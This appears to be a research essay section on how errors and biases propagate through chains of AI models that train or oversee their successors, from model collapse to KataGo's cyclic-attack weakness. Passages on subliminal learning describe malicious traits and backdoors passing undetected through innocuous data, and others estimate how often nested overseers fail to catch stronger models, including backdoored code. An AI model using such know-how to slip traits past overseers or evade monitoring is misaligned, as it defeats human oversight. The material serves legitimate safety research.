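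A benchmark on Colombian law shows how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of voting in work resembling H's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 voters erred independently and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

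Shared errors also distort supervision. Kim and colleagues used models as judges, marking another model's answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted the mistakes they shared. The bias was particularly clear for models from the same company. B_n relies on copies of A_n to judge A_(n+1), which is likely to share many of their mistakes, so B_n's ratings may contain the same bias. If A_(n+1) can predict that bias, overseer efficiency fails.

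Software engineers met this problem decades earlier, when they hoped to make aircraft and reactor controls extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes a test in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, any two versions would have failed together on about one in two million inputs. They failed together much more often, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

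Butler and Finelli also explain why testing can't establish that rare failures are independent. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably find no joint failure, and engineers might conclude the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. So although an experiment can show that errors are too closely related, it can't show that they are independent enough for a system that must almost never fail.

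MAKER's preparation shows the same limit on a smaller scale. Before the full run, the experimenters tested 10,000 random steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. That result was statistically compatible with as many as 3 such steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the whole task. The full run then revealed the difficult step that needed 18 votes. If a distilled model's worst errors occurred once in a billion decisions, a comparable test would need billions of answers that someone could reliably check.

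## Experiments on chains of models that train or supervise the next

Researchers have run many chains in which each model learns from the one before, mostly to find out what will happen as AI-written text becomes more common online. Most of these chains have no team of copies improving the answers between generations, so each round is distillation without amplification. The outcome depends mainly on what, if anything, corrects the models.

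### Copying with nothing to correct it

In the best-known experiment, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then had it generate the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block of those articles. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated the process with each new model. Each model started from the same pretrained weights.

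Later models predicted real articles less well. They also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have written. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original articles in its training data, performance fell only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues call this decline *model collapse* and trace it to three kinds of error: each dataset is a finite sample, the model can't represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best model. Sampling error alone can eliminate rare cases. Suppose one contract in 10,000 has an important promise hidden in its schedules, and each model trains on 10,000 contracts written by the previous one. A given dataset then has a 37% chance of containing no such contract. If it contains none,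 the model trained on it will probably never write one, and the case disappears from the rest of the chain.

Distillation is safer in this respect because clients supply the contracts and the model supplies only the verdicts. Rare contracts can therefore keep arriving even if the verdicts get much worse. But nobody corrects the verdicts in a chain like this, so each model is trained on the previous model's errors as if they were correct.

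### Why keeping old data limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, changed one feature of the experiment by adding each new dataset to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, starting every generation from scratch. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories when new data replaced the old, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the data accumulated.

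A simple case of linear regression explains the difference. This case also resembles distillation more closely than the story experiment does, because the questions stay the same and only the answers change. The true answer to a question x is w·x plus random noise, where w is a list of d unknown weights. The first model estimates w from T examples. It then answers the same T questions, and these answers, with fresh noise of variance σ² added, are used to train the next model.

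Let E be the error from fitting one such dataset,

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of new error, and the total after n rounds is nE. If the datasets accumulate, the nth one makes up only 1/n of the training data. Its noise moves the estimate only 1/n as far, which adds E/n² to the squared error. The total is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

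which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. A chain that discards its old data but generates a larger dataset each round falls between the two.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger datasets | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7.5 | 1.64 |

The numbers are multiples of E. Only keeping the old data puts a limit on the error.

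This remedy is hard to apply to amplification. The error stays bounded because each new round has less influence than the one before, so the hundredth model can hardly differ from the ninety-ninth. That is ideal when the only aim is to preserve correct original data, but amplification is supposed to produce better answers each round, and a chain that gave B_100's verdicts a weight of 1% would learn very little from them. The original data would also have to be H's unaided answers, which are reliable only for small questions. Developers could still keep those answers in every training set as a check on the small questions, but the answers wouldn't show whether a company should buy a rival with four hundred contracts.

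Accumulation also worked less well for one kind of image model, which was trained on photographs of faces. Its error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and later generations no longer produced details such as glasses.

### What counts as collapse

Much of the disagreement about model collapse is over the meaning of the term. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one earlier experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because they counted any rise in error, while Gerstgrasser's team saw no collapse in the same graph because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic predictions mostly come from experiments that discard all the real data, which AI companies don't do. Schaeffer and colleagues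 take the loss of rare cases more seriously.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using a different definition. In their regression problems, a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. Adding more data eventually stops helping, even if that share is only 1%. But the remaining error can be tiny. With plenty of data, it is about the square of the synthetic share times the squared difference between the true and wrong rules, so a 1% share leaves a ten-thousandth of that squared difference. For a distilled model, this means that a consistent bias in the overseer's verdicts won't average out, however many verdicts developers collect.

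Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that the error can stay small over a very long chain, even as real data shrink to a negligible share of the total. Each round needs only slightly more samples as the chain gets longer. Their proof assumes that small changes to a model's parameters change its predictions smoothly, and that the data can distinguish one set of parameters from another. They also constructed cases without such assumptions where the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even with all the original data still in the training set.

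*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) studied a chain that repeatedly estimates the centre and spread of a bell curve from all the data collected so far. Each new batch can mix fresh real data with generated data, without labels to tell them apart. If each batch contains any fixed share of real data, the estimates converge to the true values. The share can also fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. With batches of equal size, a real share of 1/ln t in round t is enough, but 1/√t is too little.

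The error can take a very long time to shrink. When more than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated centre falls roughly in proportion to t^(−2r), where r is the share of real data. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds with 10% real data, and about 10^15 times as many with 1%. A small amount of human checking could therefore keep a chain from drifting indefinitely and still have almost no effect over the few dozen rounds anyone would run.

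### Biases that grow when each model learns from the last

Cognitive scientists have long studied *iterated learning*, in which each person in a chain learns a language or a rule from the previous person's examples. In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In their theory, all learners have the same *prior*, the probability they give each possible rule before seeing any examples. Each learner studies its predecessor's examples, adopts the rule it then finds most probable, and uses that rule to write examples for the next learner.

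They proved that such a chain eventually settles on a rule that the prior favours over similar ones. Suppose a contract is ambiguous and a model assigns 55% probability to the reading in which the liability cap covers the schedules. If each model commits to the likelier reading and teaches only that, this slight preference grows into certainty. The growth depends on each model committing to the likelier reading. In an older result by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, learners who instead choose a rule at random, in proportion to its probability, reproduce the prior over time without exaggerating it.

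The main experiment used a puzzle in which some of five objects turn on a light. Each model inferred the rule from examples and wrote new examples for the next model. To create a bias, the experimenters named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen afterwards. The models then tended to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light. This conclusion became more common along the chain, especially when the examples did not show whether it was true.

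Filtering corrected only some errors. In one set of tests, the experimenters checked each proposed rule against the eight original examples and had the model revise it. With an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rules explained 7.7 of the eight examples on average, compared with 4.8 for plain copying. But the share of chains that ended with the biased conclusion about the screen rose from 70% to 80%, because the original examples were consistent with it. H's checking has the same limitation, since it removes only errors that conflict with something H knows.

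A filter aimed at the bias itself works better. In another test, models invented acronyms and tended to choose common words. An unfiltered chain that started with four common words among twenty examples ended with about 94% common words. When the filter passed only uncommon words to the next generation, the chain ended with 25%.

Most of these chains passed examples through the prompt, without training the models. One test did train a 7-billion-parameter model, over repeated rounds in which another model picked the more helpful of its answers. The answers kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth with little loss of helpfulness, though a very strong preference for brevity made the answers less useful. The experimenters could write that instruction only because they already knew about the bias toward longer answers.

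Amplified biases can also be useful. According to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, chains of simple networks can settle on a well-organised language instead of degenerating.

### A verifier between generations

Chains with an outside verifier come closer to Christiano's scheme. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied chains in which a verifier, which can be a person or a stronger model, accepts or rejects each generated example before the next model trains on it.

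In the linear-regression case, filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate of the right answer. If enough examples are accepted in each round, the distance between the model and that estimate shrinks by a constant factor per round, as the old error does in value iteration. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the chain ends. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve for several rounds because filtering removes noise, and then get worse as it takes on the bias, so early improvement is weak evidence about later rounds.

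Experiments followed the same pattern. An image model was trained first on 500 handwritten digits, then for 40 rounds on its own output. When a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits filtered that output, the model's score on a standard measure of image error fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or got worse, and with no verifier the images degenerated badly.

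These results support the claim that a strong overseer can stop errors from accumulating. They also show why overseer efficiency matters, since the error that remains is the overseer's own bias. But this verifier never changes, whereas B_n consists largely of copies of A_n, so its judgement moves with the model it is supposed to correct. Suppose each round of training moves a model's judgement halfway to its overseer's. If the overseer is H alone, the gap between the model and H halves each round. If the overseer's judgement is 10% H's and 90% the model's, the gap shrinks by only 5% a round and takes about 14 rounds to halve. If each round also adds one unit of new error in the same direction, the gap levels off at 20 units with the mixed overseer, compared with 2 units with H alone.

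### Five rounds of feedback training

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed how a model can pass on a bias even when the judge ranking its answers disfavors that bias. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that about half its answers to requests containing "can you" were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. They used these rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train the original model.

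The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%, even though GPT-4.1, given two similar answers, chose the one without the word 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 had mostly compared good answers containing "AI" with bad ones lacking it, so the reward model learned to score answers higher both for quality and for containing the word. On similar pairs, the reward model chose the answer with "AI" 77% of the time. This is a clear failure of predictor efficiency, like that of the reward model that overrated citations.

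Correcting the predictor didn't solve the problem. The experimenters also tried four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word. Choosing the best of several answers still increased the bias, because the model's good answers were the ones that contained the word. When the experimenters made answers with and without the word equally good, the bias stopped growing.

They then repeated the feedback process for five rounds. In each round, they took the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank its answers to 2,560 new requests, added these rankings to the old ones, and trained a new reward model. The bias rose to nearly 100% as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth largely suppressed it.

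The correction happened even though the judge hadn't noticed the bias. By then nearly every new answer mentioned "AI", so comparing two of them gave the reward model no information about the word, and these comparisons gradually outnumbered the misleading ones. The correction depended on the bias first becoming almost universal. It also slowed the improvement in the model's answers in the fifth round.

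This experiment has a stronger overseer, as amplification requires, but the overseer is a separate, fixed model, whereas in Christiano's chain the biased model would help to judge its successor. Each round also restarted training from the initial model, so only the rankings accumulated. H could find the bias by asking for pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect word, but would first have to suspect it. The experimenters deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and whether ordinary training produces such links is an open question. Little data may be enough, since in one test the bias grew when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it.

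### Weaker models supervising stronger ones

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, the reverse of the usual order. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measures how much of the performance gap between the two the strong model recovers. For example, the gap is 40 percentage points if the weak supervisor gets 50% of questions right and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% after training on the weak supervisor's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

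They also tested a chain in which a small model supervised a slightly larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the largest model. On chess puzzles, this worked better than having the small model supervise the largest directly, especially when the largest model was very large. The chain helped only a little in preliminary tests on language tasks, and it didn't help at all for reward models.

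Burns and colleagues thought this pattern made sense. On chess puzzles, direct supervision recovered a much smaller share of the gap as the gap widened, so several small steps had an advantage over one large step. On the other tasks, a wider gap did not reduce the share recovered. Burns and colleagues concluded that such chains might be useful but would not be enough on their own to align models much smarter than their supervisors. The result for reward models is the most discouraging for Christiano's scheme because the scheme's central task is predicting an overseer's preferences.

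Later work tested whether small steps make supervision safer as well as more accurate. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), Wenkai Yang and colleagues gave strong models two goals that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. The strong models sometimes behaved well where their weak supervisor had knowledge and badly where it didn't. This problem grew with the gap in ability, and adding a model of intermediate strength reduced it only to a limited extent. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that strong students gain most from weak supervisors whose knowledge complements their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, which would leave later models in a chain with less to gain.

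None of these chains amplifies the supervisor. Each strong model learns from a single weaker one, so no step meets the oversight lemma's condition that the overseer be more capable than the model it trains. The strong models could surpass their supervisors because they had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining. The experiments show what to expect if amplification adds nothing, but they don't test how well a team of copies would supervise.

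### Nested oversight

Joshua Engels and colleagues addressed a similar question in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a contest in which a weaker system tries to catch or contain a stronger one, and measured both sides with the Elo ratings used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning.

They fitted curves to the results of contests between language models, then used them to estimate the success of *nested oversight*. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

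| Contest | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. These rates are projections from contests between pairs of models, because the researchers did not train a chain of models to rely on one another.

Smaller steps again mean more chances to fail, so the best number of steps depends on how much easier it is to oversee than to evade oversight. If an overseer wins half the time against an opponent of equal ability, one step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task instead gives every overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, three steps 56% and four steps 52%, so two is best.

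Amplification is meant to increase the overseer's advantage. If a team of copies raised it to 800 points, two steps would succeed about 94% of the time. The contests were between single models, so they don't show how large an advantage a team would have. The advantage also seems to vary greatly between tasks. The figure for code was low, even though checking for a backdoor might seem easier than hiding one.

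### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The chains above pass on errors that someone could in principle find by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of error that such reading would miss. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write thousands of sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and trained a student model on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

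Harmful traits spread in the same way. Another teacher had learned to give malicious answers, and the experimenters also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Its student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of a set of harmless questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors can also spread this way. A model that gives a perfect score to any answer containing a secret sentence might therefore pass this flaw to its successor through verdicts that never mention the sentence.

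In the original experiments, this generally required the student and teacher to start from the same model. A short calculation shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change v, ending at θ + v. The student starts at θ and learns to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs, which can be about anything. Let J describe how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv, and one small training step changes the student's weights in the direction

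u = JᵀJv.

The dot product of the student's change u and the teacher's change v is u·v = |Jv|², which can't be negative. To a first approximation, the student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, the same change v may have a different effect on it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A shared starting point makes a student model more likely to acquire its teacher's preference, but it isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared hundreds of combinations of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students acquired more of the preference than any student in a control group. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, and the effect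 was usually less than one percentage point, although a few students acquired the preference strongly.

The preference also spread in a test of on-policy distillation, even though the student wrote all the text. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Training a model on its own work can reduce other copying errors, but it therefore doesn't prevent the preference from spreading.

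Iterated amplification would usually meet the condition for subliminal learning. Developers tend to train successive models from the same base, and copies of A_n would write much of what A_(n+1) learns from. H stands between them, but would see only sensible verdicts on contracts. If H writes the final verdict, less of A_n's output reaches the training data directly, but in the 2018 experiments a model learned to imitate H's part too. Voting among copies of A_n wouldn't help either, because every copy has the trait.

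Such a trait is hard to foresee because it depends on the model's weights as well as the meaning of the data. Cloud and colleagues found that language models asked to inspect the number sequences could not reliably detect the trait. A_(n+1) might also predict B_n's verdicts on contracts perfectly and show the trait only on other questions. Predictor efficiency would then hold on the training questions, but the premise that it extends to new ones would be false.

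Testers who can examine the model can foresee some errors that are invisible to a person reading the training data. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, researchers have recovered a teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that would explain the data, and have identified traits from the change in a student's weights. Starting each generation from a different base model would weaken the effect, but developers would have to pay for a new base model every round, and the results from Tang's team suggest that some traits would still transfer.

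## Superhuman Go programs and the errors that remained in them

Go programs have gone through far more rounds of amplification and distillation than any of the chains described so far. They became much stronger than the best human players, but they kept making a kind of mistake that a novice can easily learn to avoid.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called the group's *liberties*.

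### Tree search as amplification

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, has a neural network that takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs a tree search, trying the moves the network rates as promising, then the likely replies, and so on. It applies the network to each position it reaches and spends more of the search on the moves that still look good.

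Suppose the network gives move X a probability of 60% and move Y 10%. The search finds that X loses several stones five moves later, and devotes 70% of its effort to Y. Training then adjusts the network to give Y about 70% before any search, so the next search starts from a better guess. The network is A_n, the network with its search is B_n, and the search algorithm takes the place of H.

Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents this loop as the core idea of Christiano's scheme, and Christiano offered AlphaGo as a model of amplification. The loop stops improving when the network already predicts every change the search would make. Cotra notes a large difference between the two systems, since tree search is a fixed and well-understood algorithm, while H decides each time how to use the assistants.

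KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, trains in much the same way. It plays games against itself, and one part of its network learns to predict which move the search will choose, while another learns to predict who wins. Only the first part is distillation in Christiano's sense, because the second learns from the result of the game, which the rules of Go determine regardless of the search's evaluation.

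### An opponent that amateurs can beat

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries could not see the weights of KataGo's network, but they could run it on any position, and their search used it to predict KataGo's replies. Each adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

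The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it learned to capture large groups of stones that form a ring. This is the *cyclic attack*, and it also worked against KataGo without the repair:

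| Search steps KataGo used per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 steps per move is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary needed only 600 steps per move, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

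Human amateurs can beat this adversary, so it is not a strong Go player. It beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent. The paper describes Pelrine as a Go expert, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate.

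In these games KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. Anyone who knew the method could foresee that error. Yet professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. So KataGo was efficient relative to almost every human player, meaning that they could not predict the direction of its errors, but it was highly exploitable by a player who knew the method. Pelrine could learn the method from some game records without being better than KataGo at Go.

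### Why a ring of stones misleads the network

David Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, gave a simplified explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, the network seems to learn something like moving along the group in every direction and adding up the liberties until it reaches each end. A ring has no end, so the count includes the same liberties again and again.

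Suppose a ring of KataGo's stones has five liberties and surrounds an enemy group that has seven. If each side races to capture the other, the ring will lose. But a network that counts the ring's liberties twice gets ten, so KataGo plays elsewhere while it still has time to save the ring. Wu thinks the faulty method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that handles rings correctly.

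Searching more helps less than one might expect because the search uses the same network to evaluate positions. If nearly all the positions it examines contain the ring, nearly all the network's estimates contain the same mistake. This is the kind of shared error that made voting ineffective in the earlier calculations. A search that reaches the capture can expose the mistake, which probably explains why the adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more. But reducing that rate from 97% to 72% took about 2,400 times as much search.

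The search's mistaken choice of move also becomes the training target for the next network. The result of the game could correct the mistake only if the attacking side captures the ring. In self-play both sides use the same network, so the attacking side also evaluates the ring as safe and is unlikely to attack it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages the exploration that would expose such errors.

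The attack that beat KataGo's strongest network also worked well against a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. More rounds of training had therefore made KataGo stronger overall but also more vulnerable to this attack.

The overseer, KataGo's search, was also wrong, which matters for the safety argument because the network may have predicted the search's evaluations accurately. In that case, predictor efficiency held and KataGo still lost. The error bound for policy iteration doesn't rule out such losses either, because it depends on the largest error in any position, and a program that estimates a 99% chance of winning just before it loses is making nearly the largest error possible.

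### Three attempts to remove the flaw

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 search steps. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 search steps.

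The same thing happened with later networks. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, a new cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536. The developers added positions from this attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps. This adversary's rings were larger and more elongated than the original ones.

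They also found another kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. KataGo plays as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps of search, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues tested a more systematic defence by alternately training KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With enough search, it learned to beat that adversary more than 95% of the time and kept beating the earlier ones. But the ninth adversary, trained against the final version of KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps.

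A separate adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 steps, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. At 4,096 steps it won 4%, so the defence had made attacks considerably harder. To a human player, the attacks differed only slightly and were about equally easy to counter, but KataGo's training on one variant did not transfer reliably to the next.

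Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. The difficulty of finding failures also affects Christiano's plan to search for a model's worst behaviour, since developers can train only on the failures the search finds.

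The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, which might have made large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 search steps. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

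A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated the two and reduced the estimated probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. This was measured on 24 existing games, so it doesn't show how the network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it. The network had also learned from human games instead of self-play.

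### KataGo in 2026

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), Wu reported that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can vary in size and liberties, contain different groups, and be part of several fights at once, so there are too many combinations to cover with examples. People usually understand the idea after seeing a few rings, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

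Nate Morse, a Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that players still report complicated positions that KataGo misreads, and that its developers like to train it on these positions.

Meanwhile KataGo's average strength has kept rising. The public training run, which began in November 2020, has produced 944 networks and about 95 million training games, and KataGo's website lists a network released in April 2026 as the strongest. The ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks, which may slightly inflate them, according to the website. A weakness shared by all the networks can also go undetected in these games, because no network in the pool plays to exploit it.

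A match in July 2026 gave a better idea of KataGo's normal lead over people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points, as The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). KataGo also played with some of its settings for handicap games turned down. Shin had asked for two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

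### The exact win condition

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo stays on course because of the "crisp formal loss function" at the end of its search. The rules of Go determine who won, so each round of training has a reliable standard that does not depend on the previous network.

He contrasted this with an imagined network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for longer, and repeat the process. If nothing outside the networks checks who wins, their play can only approach whatever the original network would eventually have settled on, which may not be good Go. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this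 a serious objection, because he expects that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers.

This difference weakens Go as support for Christiano's scheme. KataGo's steady improvement shows that the loop works when an exact result corrects it, but a chain that relies on H's judgement has no such correction. The difference also makes the surviving errors more worrying. KataGo had a perfect standard for who won, a small set of legal moves and superhuman skill, yet after many rounds of search and retraining it still made errors that people could exploit. A chain that judges contracts would have a less reliable standard and many more possible inputs.

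KataGo's flaw was also easier to find because Go games have exact results. The researchers could train an adversary automatically, using whether it won each game, and the developers could check whether a repair worked. By contrast, if a supplier slips a bad clause past a model that reviews contracts, there may be no evidence of it for years.

Unlike the tree search used in Go, however, an overseer that included H might have caught this error, at least on tasks where H could understand what had gone wrong. A person who has learned that the network tends to misjudge groups that form a ring can look for such groups, which tree search has no way to do.

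KataGo also never began optimizing for anything other than winning. Its mistakes were failures of skill, the kind Christiano thought an aligned system could survive. But KataGo estimated an extremely high chance of winning in positions it was about to lose, which suggests that a model designed to consult its overseer when uncertain may fail to do so when it most needs correction.
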